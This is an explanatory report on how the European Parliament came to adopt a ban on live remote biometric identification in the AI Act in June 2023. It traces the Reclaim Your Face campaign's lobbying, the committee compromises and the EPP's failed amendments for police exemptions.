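# Ella Jakubowska and the European Parliament's June 2023 vote to ban live facial recognition in public spaces

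## The Commission's 2021 proposal and the campaign for a wider ban

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its position on the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Parliament's official summary of the vote. The position included a ban on live facial recognition in public spaces, with no exemption for the police. The vote did not make law, and the law that followed is weaker. The final text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints in *Article 5*, lets police use live systems to look for suspects of serious crimes and to prevent terrorist attacks.

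Ella Jakubowska had worked for the ban as a senior policy advisor at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights organisations. Ten non-profit groups founded EDRi in 2002, and by 2022 it had more than 40 members. Since October 2020 it has coordinated Reclaim Your Face, a coalition campaigning against what it calls biometric mass surveillance, meaning the use of biometric systems in public spaces on people who are not individually suspected of anything. The AI Act does not define the term. Jakubowska led EDRi's policy work on facial recognition and biometrics. According to her author profile accompanying Chander and Jakubowska's *European Parliament on AI Act*, she also led its work on a proposed regulation against child sexual abuse material online and on Prüm II, a proposal on how police forces exchange information.

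Two weeks after the vote, in EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), Jakubowska called it the biggest achievement to date for the eighty organisations and quarter of a million people behind the campaign. According to the same article, under what Parliament had agreed, people could still unlock their phones with their faces, and police could still search recorded footage for a face if a judge authorised it.

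### Remote biometric identification

Suppose police mount cameras over a town square and connect them to a watchlist, a database of photographs of wanted people. Software detects each passing face, measures it, and compares it with every entry on the list. If a face is close enough to an entry, the software alerts an officer. The Commission official Kilian Gross used nearly the same example to explain the ban to member state governments in a September 2021 presentation on the prohibited practices. In his version, the cameras check all faces in the square against a police database (Gross (2021), *AI Act proposal*). The software has to check everyone who crosses the square because it must measure a face before it can determine that the face is not on the list.

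The legal name for this is remote biometric identification, or RBI. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) defines it as identifying people at a distance by comparing their biometric data with a reference database, without knowing beforehand whether the person sought will be there. The definition covers any type of biometric data, so it includes systems that recognise people by their gait as well as by their face.

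Unlocking a phone is a different operation, in which the phone checks whether the face of the person holding it matches the one its owner has stored. Lawyers call this authentication or verification. The Commission did not intend to restrict it, and Gross put it in the lowest risk class, "permitted with no restrictions".

The Commission also separated real-time RBI from post RBI. A real-time system captures, compares and identifies at once or almost at once, while the person is still in front of the camera. Post RBI analyses existing footage or pictures after "a significant delay". Gross gave the example of analysing selected video to identify offenders after the G20 summit in Hamburg. The Commission added that nobody should escape the rules on real-time use by building in a minor delay, but it did not define either kind of delay in minutes or hours.

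### What the Commission proposed

The proposal of 21 April 2021 sorted AI systems by risk, with a short list of prohibited practices at the top. One of them, in Article 5(1)(d), was the use of real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Such spaces included any physical place the public can enter, whoever owns it and whether or not entry requires a ticket, so shops, cinemas and most transport infrastructure counted along with streets. Homes, offices, private clubs and online spaces did not count. The prohibition covered only law enforcement use and did not stop companies from selling the systems.

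It also had three exemptions. Police could use real-time RBI where this was strictly necessary for one of the following:

- a targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's life or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack;
- the detection, localisation, identification or prosecution of someone suspected of an offence on the list that the EU uses for the European Arrest Warrant, provided that the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned.

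The arrest warrant list has 32 offences. The Commission kept all of them, though it conceded in its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) that live identification would be far more necessary and proportionate for some than for others.

Each use under an exemption needed prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority. The police had to give reasons, and the judge or authority had to be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use was necessary and proportionate. This meant weighing the harm that might occur without the system against the consequences for the rights of everyone concerned. Each use also had to be limited in time, place and the people covered. In justified urgent cases, the police could start using the system without authorisation and request it during or after use.

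The exemptions would have applied only where a member state wrote them into national law, and a state could adopt some of them or none. The draft set fines for companies of up to €30 million or 6 per cent of annual turnover, but Gross told the governments that each state would decide whether to fine public authorities and how much. A government could therefore have chosen not to fine its own police for breaking the ban.

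The proposal classed RBI outside the ban, including post RBI, as "high-risk", meaning a system would be lawful if it met certain requirements. An outside body would have to assess the system before it reached the market. The system would have to log when it ran, which database it searched and which inputs led to a match, and people would have to be able to oversee it.

### Three objections, and the case for the draft

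EDRi first responded, in *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance*, that the Commission had acknowledged some of the dangers but left most biometric mass surveillance legal. The Reclaim Your Face coalition was a little warmer. Its *Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban on biometric mass surveillance*, published the following year, described the draft as a direct result of work by civil society organisations like its own. That gives the organisations generous credit, since the Commission had set out its plans for AI legislation in a white paper in February 2020, eight months before the coalition started. But the coalition also thought the ban was weak, because it left out post RBI, applied only to the police, and had exemptions wide enough to serve as a "blueprint" for the surveillance it was supposed to stop.

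The campaign soon gained support from two official EU bodies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Two days after the proposal, the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, regretted that the Commission had ignored earlier calls for a moratorium on RBI in public spaces, as Pingen reported in *EDPS Comments on Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal* (2021). The Commission had meanwhile asked both bodies for a formal opinion, which they adopted on 18 June. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) supported the campaign on all three points.

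The Commission treated live systems more harshly than post RBI, which works from recordings, because live systems act immediately and leave little opportunity to check or correct a result. An officer with a recording can look twice before anyone stops a passer-by. This is a sound argument about wrong matches, but Reclaim Your Face was mostly worried about correct ones, where the delay does nothing to help the person identified. It pointed out that post RBI was far more common than live use, and that it would let the authorities go back hours, days or months to identify journalists or people seeking reproductive healthcare. The EDPB and EDPS made the same point about political protests, which many people may avoid if they expect the police to run the footage through such a system afterwards. They also found it unclear why a delay should count as a mitigating factor when a mass system can identify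 thousands of people in a few hours.

In *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement*, Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas (2023) defend police use of post RBI as a forensic tool with a long record of success. They object even to requiring a judge's approval first, because a suspect may get away in the meantime. They are concerned with investigations of particular crimes, a narrower use than the one the campaign feared. The Commission's draft did not distinguish between the two.

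The Commission had a better reason for applying the ban only to the police than the campaign allowed. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, already prohibits biometric identification in principle, with limited exceptions, but it does not apply to law enforcement. Police fall under a separate directive, which permits biometric identification where EU or national law authorises it and safeguards are in place. Gross explained that the new ban would fill this gap in the law on policing. But Gross's own example of a private system shows how much the GDPR's exceptions can allow. Since July 2019 the Danish football club Brøndby IF had used real-time facial recognition outside its stadium to identify people banned from matches. The Danish data protection authority had approved the system under safeguards that included keeping it off the internet. Every other supporter in the queue had to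 pass the same cameras. Under the Commission's draft this would have stayed legal as a high-risk use.

Reclaim Your Face pointed out that local councils, supermarket owners, shopping centre managers and universities could also use facial recognition. The data protection authorities thought the purpose made little difference, since private security cameras with the same software threaten the same rights. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas also noticed the imbalance and asked why the Commission seemed to trust private companies more than the police. Unlike the campaign, which wanted to restrict everyone's use, they wanted to give the police more freedom.

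The exemptions were the hardest point, and the Parliament later divided over them. The European Commission held that a substantial public interest outweighed the risks in the three situations. Gross gave the governments examples chosen to make this easy to accept, each involving a definite event after which the use of RBI would end. In one, police use RBI to find a kidnapped child quickly. In another, they have credible indications of an attack on a football match and activate the system at strategic places some hours before kick-off. In the third, they believe a murderer is on the train from Madrid to Barcelona and use the cameras at the station to search for that one person for a limited period.

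Jakubowska read the same clause differently. The draft, she wrote for EDRi, would have permitted facial recognition cameras on every street to look for crimes that included smuggling exotic plants. Trafficking in endangered plant species is indeed on the arrest warrant list. The text gives less support for "every street", since it required a separate authorisation for each use and limits on its time and place. The EDPB and EDPS doubted that such limits would hold in practice. They thought there would almost always be enough possible suspects to justify running the systems continuously, whatever the further conditions. The word "blueprint" also has a practical basis, because police who are to find a kidnapped child quickly, or scan a stadium crowd at a few hours' notice, need cameras, software and a database that are already in place. The Commission's safeguards governed when police could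 turn such a system on but did little to stop a city from building one. Once a system existed, only the authority that signed the authorisations could keep exceptional use from becoming routine. Nobody could know in 2021 how strict those authorities would be, and it would probably have varied a good deal from one country to another.

The two data protection bodies concluded that no set of exemptions would be adequate. They called for a general ban, in any context, on the automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces, including gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice and keystrokes as well as faces. Their main legal ground was proportionality, because such a system in an airport or a train station processes the data of an indiscriminate number of people to identify a few. They added that nobody had yet worked out how to inform all those people properly. In a statement quoted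 by Computer Weekly, the heads of the two bodies said that RBI "means the end of anonymity" in such places. The opinion was advisory, and the Commission did not change its text.

### How a proposal becomes law

A wider ban therefore had to come from the Parliament and the Council, the two institutions that could rewrite the draft. In the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the Commission proposes a law, and the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a single text. Each first settles its own version. In the Parliament, committees do most of this work, and the internal market committee (IMCO) and the civil liberties committee (LIBE) jointly led on the AI Act. Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache were the rapporteurs, the members who draft the Parliament's text and negotiate it with a "shadow" from each of the other political groups.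 Members table amendments, the negotiators work them into compromises, and the committees vote. This produces only what Computer Weekly called a "draft negotiating mandate". The plenary, the sitting of the whole Parliament, then adopts, amends or rejects it. The plenary vote on the AI Act took place on 14 June 2023. Once the mandate is adopted, the Parliament's negotiators take it into trilogues, closed talks with the Council and the Commission, where they may give up any part of it. The Parliament and the Council must then both approve the final text for it to become law. The first trilogue on the AI Act began on the evening of the plenary vote, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*.

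The governments in the Council had agreed on their own version in December 2022. They kept the exemptions for live police use and, as Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas describe, added more offences that could justify it. That left only the Parliament to take up the campaign's wider ban.

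## How Reclaim Your Face lobbied members of Parliament, 2021 to May 2023

### The citizens' initiative

The campaign began lobbying the Parliament before the Commission published its draft. Its first tool was a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition that asks the Commission to propose a law. If the organisers collect a million signatures from at least seven member states, the Commission has to respond and members of the Parliament debate the demand, as EDRi explained early in the signature drive. The Commission registered this initiative on 7 January 2021 (European Commission, 2021), and Jakubowska presented it at a conference later that year.

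The initiative closed on 1 August 2022 with "almost 80 thousand" signatures, about 8 per cent of what it needed, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022). Nearly 30,000 came from Germany. These are the campaign's own figures, and no certified total exists because national authorities never verified the signatures. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2023)787* (2023) lists the seven initiatives that went through verification from 2020 onwards, and this one is not among them. The coalition blamed the shortfall partly on its refusal to buy targeted advertising on social media, which it said all six successful initiatives had used.

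EDRi's later figure of a quarter of a million supporters is about three times the 80,000, so it must include people who backed the demand in ways other than signing it. The coalition also said that its 76 member organisations represented over half a million supporters, but that figure measures the size of the organisations and is weak evidence of how many of those people had heard of the campaign. The 80,000 is the most reliable of the three numbers because each of those people signed the demand itself.

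The petition was still useful in Brussels. The coalition wrote to MEPs about it before the Commission's draft appeared, and cited the running total of signatures whenever it made requests of them. It also reported that an unnamed insider at the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, had called it the "most politically powerful ECI ever". This is weak evidence of the petition's influence, because the source is anonymous and the coalition was reporting praise for its own campaign.

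### The October 2021 resolution

The first real test came in October 2021, when the Parliament voted on a report about police use of AI that Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian social democrat, had drafted for the civil liberties committee. EDRi called the report a "litmus test" of whether its positions could win broad support. The EPP proposed four amendments that would have let police keep using predictive policing and biometric mass surveillance, according to an EDRi statement carried by Common Dreams (2021). Organisations in the coalition joined the effort to defeat the amendments, and MEPs voted them down. The Parliament then adopted the resolution by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to Engadget's *European Parliament calls for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces*.

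The resolution was not binding, and its demands differed by technology. According to the summary in Reclaim Your Face's *Our voices have been heard*, MEPs asked for a moratorium on facial identification by police until someone could show that it respected fundamental rights. For gait, voice and other features, they wanted a permanent prohibition in public spaces. They also called on the Commission to ban any biometric processing for law enforcement "that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces". The campaign celebrated this last paragraph the most, but it applied only to law enforcement, so the owners of shops and stadiums could have kept running their own systems. It also left open which uses lead to mass surveillance. An MEP could have voted for it in good conscience while believing that a brief, judge-approved search for one murderer did not lead to mass surveillance.

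### The open letter and the five demands

Benifei and Tudorache finished their joint draft report on the AI Act in April 2022 and left RBI out. IAPP's *MEPs finalized draft artificial intelligence proposal* listed biometric recognition among the issues they had yet to resolve. Jakubowska complained that the draft had "not yet guaranteed us this basic freedom" from surveillance but expected the negotiators to add that guarantee. She had reason to expect this because many shadow rapporteurs already supported a full ban and Benifei had strongly backed one in public, as EDRi's *The European Parliament must go further to empower people* explained.

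On 10 May 2022, the day before the two committees debated the draft, 53 organisations wrote to all MEPs. In the letter, which is available as Article 19's *Open letter to MEPs* (2022), they asked for three amendments to the Commission's ban and made two further requests about related technologies. The coalition later listed these as its five demands:

- extend the prohibition to all private as well as public actors;
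- include all uses of RBI in publicly accessible spaces, whether real-time or post;
- delete the exemptions;
- stop discriminatory or manipulative biometric categorisation, which sorts people by traits such as ethnicity or gender;
- properly address the risks of emotion recognition, which infers people's feelings from their faces or bodies.

To keep the ban from covering phones and passport gates, the signatories proposed a recital that would count a use as "remote" if the cameras were far enough away to scan several people and could in theory identify some of them without their knowledge. A system would still count as remote if its operator put up a warning notice. The signatories also asked MEPs to turn the October resolution into binding law. They argued that the Commission's exemptions would in practice authorise what data protection law already forbade.

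Campaigners met MEPs in the weeks and months before the June deadline for amendments. The coalition mentioned these meetings in two accounts but did not name the members or give dates, so no meeting can be matched to a particular amendment.

### Counting the amendments

MEPs on the two committees tabled hundreds of amendments on biometrics. Reclaim Your Face sorted the amendments by position and counted 177 MEPs in favour of a stronger ban.

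| Position | MEPs who tabled amendments | MEPs the campaign counted |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all RBI in public spaces, real-time and post | 24 | 158 |
| Ban all real-time RBI in public spaces, by anyone | 18 | 18 |
| Remove all the exemptions | 1 | 1 |
| Ban in principle, but less restrictive | 14 | 14 |
| No ban, high-risk rules only | 3 | 3 |
| Mixed, some amendments stronger and some weaker | 7 | 7 |

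The coalition did not show how it reached 177, but the number appears to be 158 plus 18 plus 1. If so, only 43 of the 177 had tabled anything. The other 134, about three quarters of the total, were counted because a colleague had. The coalition justified counting them by saying that the 24 included rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate for their groups, and that some members had signed on behalf of their whole group.

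This is a fair sign of where a group's leadership stood, but members sometimes vote against their own negotiators. The coalition also applied the method to one side only. Both of the EPP's shadow rapporteurs were among the 14 who wanted a looser ban, so the same method would have counted the whole EPP, the largest group in the Parliament, on their side. Among the members who tabled amendments, 43 wanted a stronger ban and 17 wanted a weaker one or none. That is still a clear lead, but it covers only members who cared enough to write amendments and does not predict a plenary vote. Even 177 members would have been only a quarter of the Parliament.

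Dozens of MEPs went beyond the five demands. They proposed to stop police from using private face databases and to ban building such databases by scraping images from the internet or CCTV. The industry trade body Eurosmart warned in its *Position paper on proposed amendments on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) that four of the proposed amendments would completely ban real-time use by police, and it proposed principles for overseeing that use.

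### Benifei and Tudorache

The two rapporteurs initially held different positions. Benifei, an Italian social democrat, wanted the full ban. Parltrack's *Activities of Brando BENIFEI related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists his amendments. One amendment rewrote the Commission's recital on live police use to state that there was "little difference" in impact between real-time and post systems. The rewritten recital also called for a ban on both their sale and their use, whereas the campaign had asked only for a ban on use.

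Benifei repeated the commitment at an event in the Parliament while members were still working on their position. Patrick Breyer, the German Green-group MEP who moderated, described the event in *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*. Benifei and nine other MEPs hosted about 20 organisations, and EDRi spoke first. Benifei promised to do his best to get "a complete ban in the Parliament", covering public and private actors and both real-time and retrospective use. He also gave a tactical reason, which was that the Parliament needed to open with a comprehensive demand because the Council had a very different stance.

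Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, changed his mind. According to the campaign, which paraphrased him without quoting, he said in 2021 that prohibition was not the right approach to RBI. In May 2022 he announced that he would table amendments for a wider ban, and by the campaign's count he then supported all its demands except the one on post use. He explained the change to Politico that September, in remarks relayed by Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*. "The mood has changed," he said, and a majority of his group now supported a ban. Renew had concluded that exemptions for the police would be very difficult to control. This is close to what the campaign had been arguing, although Tudorache did not credit the campaign in the reported remarks.

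### The committee deal of spring 2023

By April 2023 the negotiators had a compromise that banned real-time remote biometric identification but not retrospective use. Some of them then proposed banning AI tools for the general monitoring of private communications. The negotiators dropped this proposal after the EPP objected. In exchange, according to Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*, the EPP had to accept extending the biometric ban to retrospective use, except for serious crimes with a judge's prior approval. The groups agreed to this on 27 April.

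Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act', EPP lobbying*, published on 13 June, says the EPP "obtained" the exemption for post use after the committees rejected its amendment on 11 May. This order cannot be right, because *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*, by the agency's own reporter, Mangin, had already described the exemption as part of the April deal. The word "obtained" is easier to defend. The EPP gave ground from the earlier compromise, which did not ban post use at all, but it secured an important exemption for the police from the full ban that Benifei and the campaign wanted.

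The groups had agreed not to table alternative amendments, but the EPP kept some freedom to contest the biometric ban. On the eve of the committee vote, Benifei confirmed in Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament* that the issue would get a separate vote because it was "not part of the compromise". Biometric Update's *EU pols divided on AI Act as deadline nears* reported that some liberals were also uneasy about the bans, and that Tudorache expected to hold his breath "until the last second".

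The ban survived comfortably on 11 May, but the reported figures conflict. Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* gives 58 for, 10 against and 36 abstentions. European Pirates' *AI Act* (2023), a press release from Breyer's party, gives 57:36:10, which in the usual order would mean 36 against and 10 abstentions. The second count fits better because the EPP opposed the ban and had 29 members voting that day. In both counts, more than half of those taking part supported the ban.

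The committees then voted on the whole text. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists by name 83 members in favour, 7 against and 12 abstaining, although the Parliament's press release and Agence Europe both gave 84 in favour. The vote reveals little about members' views on facial recognition because it covered the whole text. Of the 29 EPP members, 26 voted for it even though it contained a ban that their group opposed. Nobody from The Left voted for it, and the group's four votes against included those of Anne-Sophie Pelletier and Kateřina Konečná, whom Reclaim Your Face had listed as supporters of the campaign in 2021.

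The text met most of the five demands. According to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the vote, it banned real-time RBI in public spaces, and it banned post RBI apart from the police exemption agreed in April. It also banned biometric categorisation by sensitive characteristics, the scraping of images to build face databases, and emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and education. Jakubowska said she was "delighted" in a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *MEPs vote in raft of amendments to EU AI Act*. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, also in the coalition, welcomed the changes but was much harder on the exemption. He considered post RBI the more dangerous kind and thought a partial ban was worse than no rule, because it could appear to permit something already illegal.

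### How much the lobbying caused

On the day of the committee vote, EDRi declared in *EU Parliament sends a global message to protect human rights from AI* (2023) that the Parliament had heeded civil society's demands. The order of events is consistent with that claim. The rapporteurs' April 2022 draft had nothing on remote biometric identification. The coalition sent its letter in May, MEPs tabled similar amendments in June, and the committees adopted much of the content a year later. Tudorache changed his mind during the months when campaigners were meeting MEPs.

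Much of the support, however, predated the letter, and most of the groups already either favoured a ban or firmly opposed one. EDRi had named Benifei and many of the shadows as supporters three weeks earlier. At the committee debate on 11 May 2022, the day after the letter, several social democrats had already announced that they would table a ban, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*. Greens/EFA were advocating a legislative ban when the Commission published its draft in 2021, and cited a YouGov survey in ten countries in which 55 per cent of those with an opinion opposed facial recognition in public spaces. In *Biometric mass surveillance*, written after the amendment deadline, Breyer said he had demanded a ban throughout his mandate. The EPP had announced in January 2021 that it wanted to regulate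 the technology rather than ban it.

The match between the demands and the text does not settle whether the campaign influenced MEPs either, because the EDPB and EDPS had called for the same changes to the RBI clause eleven months before the open letter. MEPs seem to have copied one passage from the two authorities. The October 2021 resolution's paragraph on other human features lists "gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice" and then other biometric and behavioural signals. *Data protection authorities call for a ban on the automated recognition*, a parliamentary question by Christine Anderson (2021), cites nearly the same list, in the same order, from the authorities' opinion. Anderson sat with the right-wing Identity and Democracy group, so the opinion was reaching members well outside the campaign's usual allies. The coalition counts the opinion among its own successes but does not show that it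 played any part in it.

Renew is a more promising place to look for an effect, since its support turned a large minority into a likely majority, but that support also has another possible explanation. In November 2021 the new German government, which included the liberal party of Renew's shadow rapporteur, Svenja Hahn, had promised to rule out biometric recognition in public. Reclaim Your Face claims that promise as a win for its German members, who had campaigned for it at home. If they did influence it, some of the pressure on Renew may have come through the German government, but the only evidence the campaign gives is the order of events.

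The campaign probably had the most influence on the ban on post RBI. Tudorache had not accepted that part of the ban in 2022, and the compromise left it out until the last weeks. Negotiators then added it in a trade over the monitoring of private messages, which they could make because 24 members had tabled a ban on post use ten months before. It is unknown how many of the 24 would have done so without the campaign, though Benifei, at least, seems to have needed little persuading.

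## The vote of 14 June 2023 and the failed EPP amendments

### What Parliament adopted

The plenary left the biometric bans as the committees had written them. EDRi described the adopted position as word for word the committee text, although members had tried to change it in both directions. The European Parliament published the result as numbered amendments to the Commission's draft. In Article 5, the list of prohibited practices, it banned:

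- the use of real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces, by anyone and for any purpose, without the Commission's three exemptions;
- the use of post RBI on recorded footage of those spaces, unless a judge has authorised it in advance and police strictly need it for a targeted search connected with a specific serious crime that has already taken place.

The committees' bans on sensitive biometric categorisation, on emotion recognition in four settings and on the untargeted scraping of facial images also survived. The ban on live RBI covered only its use, so companies could still have sold live systems. Benifei had wanted to prevent such sales. Biometric identification, categorisation and emotion recognition outside the bans were classified as high-risk.

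The exception for post RBI was narrower than most descriptions of it. Pingen (2023), in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*, summarised it as covering the prosecution of serious crimes after judicial authorisation, and the rapporteurs described it similarly. But the adopted text took its definition of a serious crime from Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers offences with a cross-border dimension. The article lists terrorism, human trafficking and the sexual exploitation of women and children, drug trafficking, arms trafficking, money laundering, corruption, counterfeiting of means of payment, computer crime and organised crime, but not murder or kidnapping.

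### Three cases under the two texts

Suppose a child goes missing at a railway station, and the police want to compare every face on the station's live cameras with the child's photograph. The first exemption in the Commission's proposal covered missing children. In a country that adopted it, police could have asked a judge or an independent authority for permission, or in an emergency started at once and asked afterwards. Under Parliament's text, no judge could have permitted the search. Officers could still have watched the cameras themselves and shown the photograph to passengers, but they could have used facial recognition on recorded footage only if they linked the disappearance to a crime on the treaty list, such as trafficking. That condition would have excluded a child who had wandered off and, on a literal reading, a child abducted for a reason unconnected with any listed crime.

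The second case is a murder. Police have footage of the street from the night before, the killer's face is visible, and they want to search a database for it. The Commission's draft treated this as a high-risk use, which needed no judge's approval unless another law required it. Parliament's text required a judge's approval and allowed such searches only for listed crimes. A judge could therefore have approved the search if the killing was a terrorist attack or the work of an organised gang, but not for a murder with no such connection. Benifei probably did not intend this, since he assured the plenary that police could use recorded footage to pursue crimes already committed, under a judge's control.

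In the third case, a supermarket connects the cameras at its entrance to a list of people it has caught shoplifting. The Commission's ban applied only to law enforcement, so the supermarket could have run the system as a high-risk use, subject to data protection law. Parliament's text removed that limit and prohibited the system, because a supermarket is a publicly accessible space. The text also stopped the supermarket from searching its recordings in the same way, because only the police could use the exception for recorded footage. The supermarket could still have kept ordinary cameras and given a recording to the police after a theft.

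The campaign's wider ban made the clearest difference in places such as supermarkets, where nobody in the plenary debate defended the use of live remote biometric identification (RBI). The EPP fought instead for an exception allowing live RBI in searches for missing children.

### The EPP's amendments

Members had until 7 June to table amendments for the plenary, according to Agence Europe's *Political groups divided on remote biometric identification ahead of European Parliament vote*. The EPP proposed letting police use real-time RBI to search for missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and find people suspected of serious crimes. Accounts of the third purpose differ. The Irish Times' *Battle over facial recognition as EU makes groundbreaking AI law* (2023) described it as covering crimes that carry a sentence of at least three years, while Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso's *MEPs endorse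 blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*, for Euronews, said it covered criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant. Each account probably gives half of the condition, because the Commission's clause had combined the list of arrest warrant offences with the three-year threshold, and Agence Europe reported that the EPP wanted to return to the Commission's provisions.

The group also proposed a recital stating that, in extraordinary circumstances, the "substantial benefits to society" of real-time biometrics in public spaces, particularly to children's safety, could outweigh the risks. A recital could not have created an exemption by itself, but it would have put Parliament on record as accepting the reasoning behind the exemptions just as its negotiators began talks with governments that wanted them.

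AMBER Alert Europe, a foundation that works on missing children, wrote to MEPs in support of the Commission's wording. Its chairman, Frank Hoen, pointed out that the committee text allowed RBI for crimes such as money laundering and corruption, and argued that police should also be able to use it to save a child's life. He did not mention that the committees had allowed such use only on recorded footage. Hoen had still identified a weakness in the text, since a judge could have approved a search of recordings for a corrupt official but not for a missing child.

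The other groups objected to the amendments partly because they thought the matter was settled. The European Conservative reported that the EPP said it had kept the freedom to propose changes to the agreed text, while other groups denied any such understanding. In the plenary debate, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, asked the EPP's Andreas Schwab whether it was acceptable to stab his own group's negotiators in the back. Schwab replied that the EPP had also requested a separate vote on the issue in committee and that its position had been clear from the start.

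Schwab was right about the committee vote, since Benifei himself had announced that it was outside the compromise. But the EPP lost that vote and then tabled new wording to reopen the question. It also kept what it had gained from the April deal, in which the other groups dropped their ban on general monitoring of private communications. Those groups had reason to feel cheated, even if the EPP broke no explicit promise.

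### The debate of 13 June

Deirdre Clune, who opened for the EPP, did not mention facial recognition, according to the European Parliament's verbatim record, *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023). Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member of the group, argued for the amendments. He said that "every second counts" when a child goes missing, because 76 per cent of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours of disappearing. He called the Commission's proposal balanced and asked for the technology to be allowed only in very targeted situations.

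Lenaers gave no source for the 76 per cent. The same figure appears in AMBER Alert Europe's letter, which is probably where he found it. In the letter, Hoen attributed it to "European data as well as FBI research" without naming a study. The figure measures how quickly children died among those who were abducted and later found dead, not the likelihood that a missing child has been abducted or that an abducted child will die. Hoen also mentioned that more than 250,000 children are reported missing in the EU each year, and a reader who combined the two numbers could easily conclude that three-quarters of those children were in mortal danger.

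The figure does support the need for speed, but that need also counts against relying on RBI. Within three hours, somebody has to notice that the child is gone and report it, the police have to obtain a photograph and start the search, and the child has to pass a connected camera with their face visible. No EPP speaker cited a case in which live RBI had found a missing child. It might still do so, and the benefit to the rare child found in time would be enormous.

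Geoffroy Didier, a French member of the EPP, argued on general security grounds. He listed the three exemptions, described them as precise and limited, and accused left-wing groups of putting ideology above protecting children and arresting criminals. He said they would have to explain themselves to the public. But Schwab told Lagodinsky that the EPP wanted only two exemptions, for missing children and terrorism. He left out the one for serious crimes, which was by far the broadest because police always have suspects to look for. The EPP's most persuasive examples therefore did little to justify the exemption police would probably have used most.

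Benifei had opened the debate by saying that the cameras had no proven security benefit but did have proven risks of abuse, discrimination and inaccuracy, particularly for women, people who are not white, and children. Lower accuracy on children would also make the systems less useful for finding a missing child, but neither Benifei nor Lenaers mentioned this. In closing, Benifei replied to the EPP that the text already let police act "when the worst happens", through post RBI under a judge's control. This answered Didier's argument about catching criminals better than it answered Lenaers, who wanted to find the child before any harm was done.

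Petar Vitanov, who had drafted the October 2021 report, accused the EPP of making the bans meaningless. He described a Pentagon project in which an AI system failed to detect any of eight troops. Some had somersaulted for 300 metres, some had used cardboard boxes and one had dressed up as a tree. Vitanov concluded that people who want to hide from AI will always manage it, and that the innocent will suffer. The story proves little about this question, because the system was trying to detect human beings, not match faces, and a kidnapped child is not trying to hide. His stronger argument was that a technology with racially biased results is flawed whoever uses it, so neither a democratic government nor a judge's approval fixes the problem.

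Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), does not fit Didier's description of the opposition. He said that he usually voted against EU laws but supported this one because it protected people's rights. He opposed RBI in public spaces both live and afterwards, which made him stricter than the text he was defending. He argued that exceptions always expand, beginning with terrorists, missing children and serious crime, then extending to other suspects, until gradually everyone is under surveillance. In a press statement quoted in The European Conservative's *Biometric surveillance ban upheld as EU Parliament adopts AI Act*, Markus Buchheit of the German party AfD also attacked the EPP from the right, comparing its position to that of the Chinese Communist Party.

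China came up so often that Javier Zarzalejos of the EPP complained that members were using it to silence legitimate concerns. He said his group was proposing specific exceptions under the European rule of law. His complaint was fair to some of the speeches, but other members had already answered it. Lagodinsky pointed out that police in Russia had used facial recognition to pull people out of the metro and arrest them for political reasons, and that this too had happened under criminal law. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech member of the Green group, asked colleagues to imagine the worst politician in their own country in control of such a system. On this point, at least, the two sides were arguing about the same question, whether judges and time limits are a sufficient safeguard. The answer depends on who will be governing in ten years.

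They also disagreed over the word "targeted". Pilar del Castillo Vera of the EPP wanted each use to have a judge's authorisation and a time limit. Earlier in the debate, Patrick Breyer had objected, much as the EDPB and EDPS had, that thousands of people are wanted under judges' orders at any time. This is the most serious objection to the exemption for suspects, and no EPP speaker answered it. It is much weaker against a search for one missing child, which ends when police find the child.

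The two sides mostly did not address each other's arguments about whether the technology works. Breyer told the chamber that biometric mass surveillance had never found a terrorist and that up to 99 per cent of its alerts were false, but he cited no study for either claim. Even if he was right, police might accept 99 false alerts to find one kidnapped child. That decision would require weighing the child's chances against the burden on the 99 people whom officers stopped and the loss of privacy for everyone else who passed the cameras, but Lenaers and Breyer each considered only one side.

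### The votes

The plenary could have restored the exemptions by adopting the EPP's new wording or by rejecting the committees' amendments 220 to 223, which removed the exemptions from the Commission's draft. When Parliament rejects a committee amendment, the Commission's original wording stands. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists the individual votes on the Act, including a vote on amendments 220 to 223 and votes on amendment 800 (a new recital) and the first part of amendment 801 (a new article).

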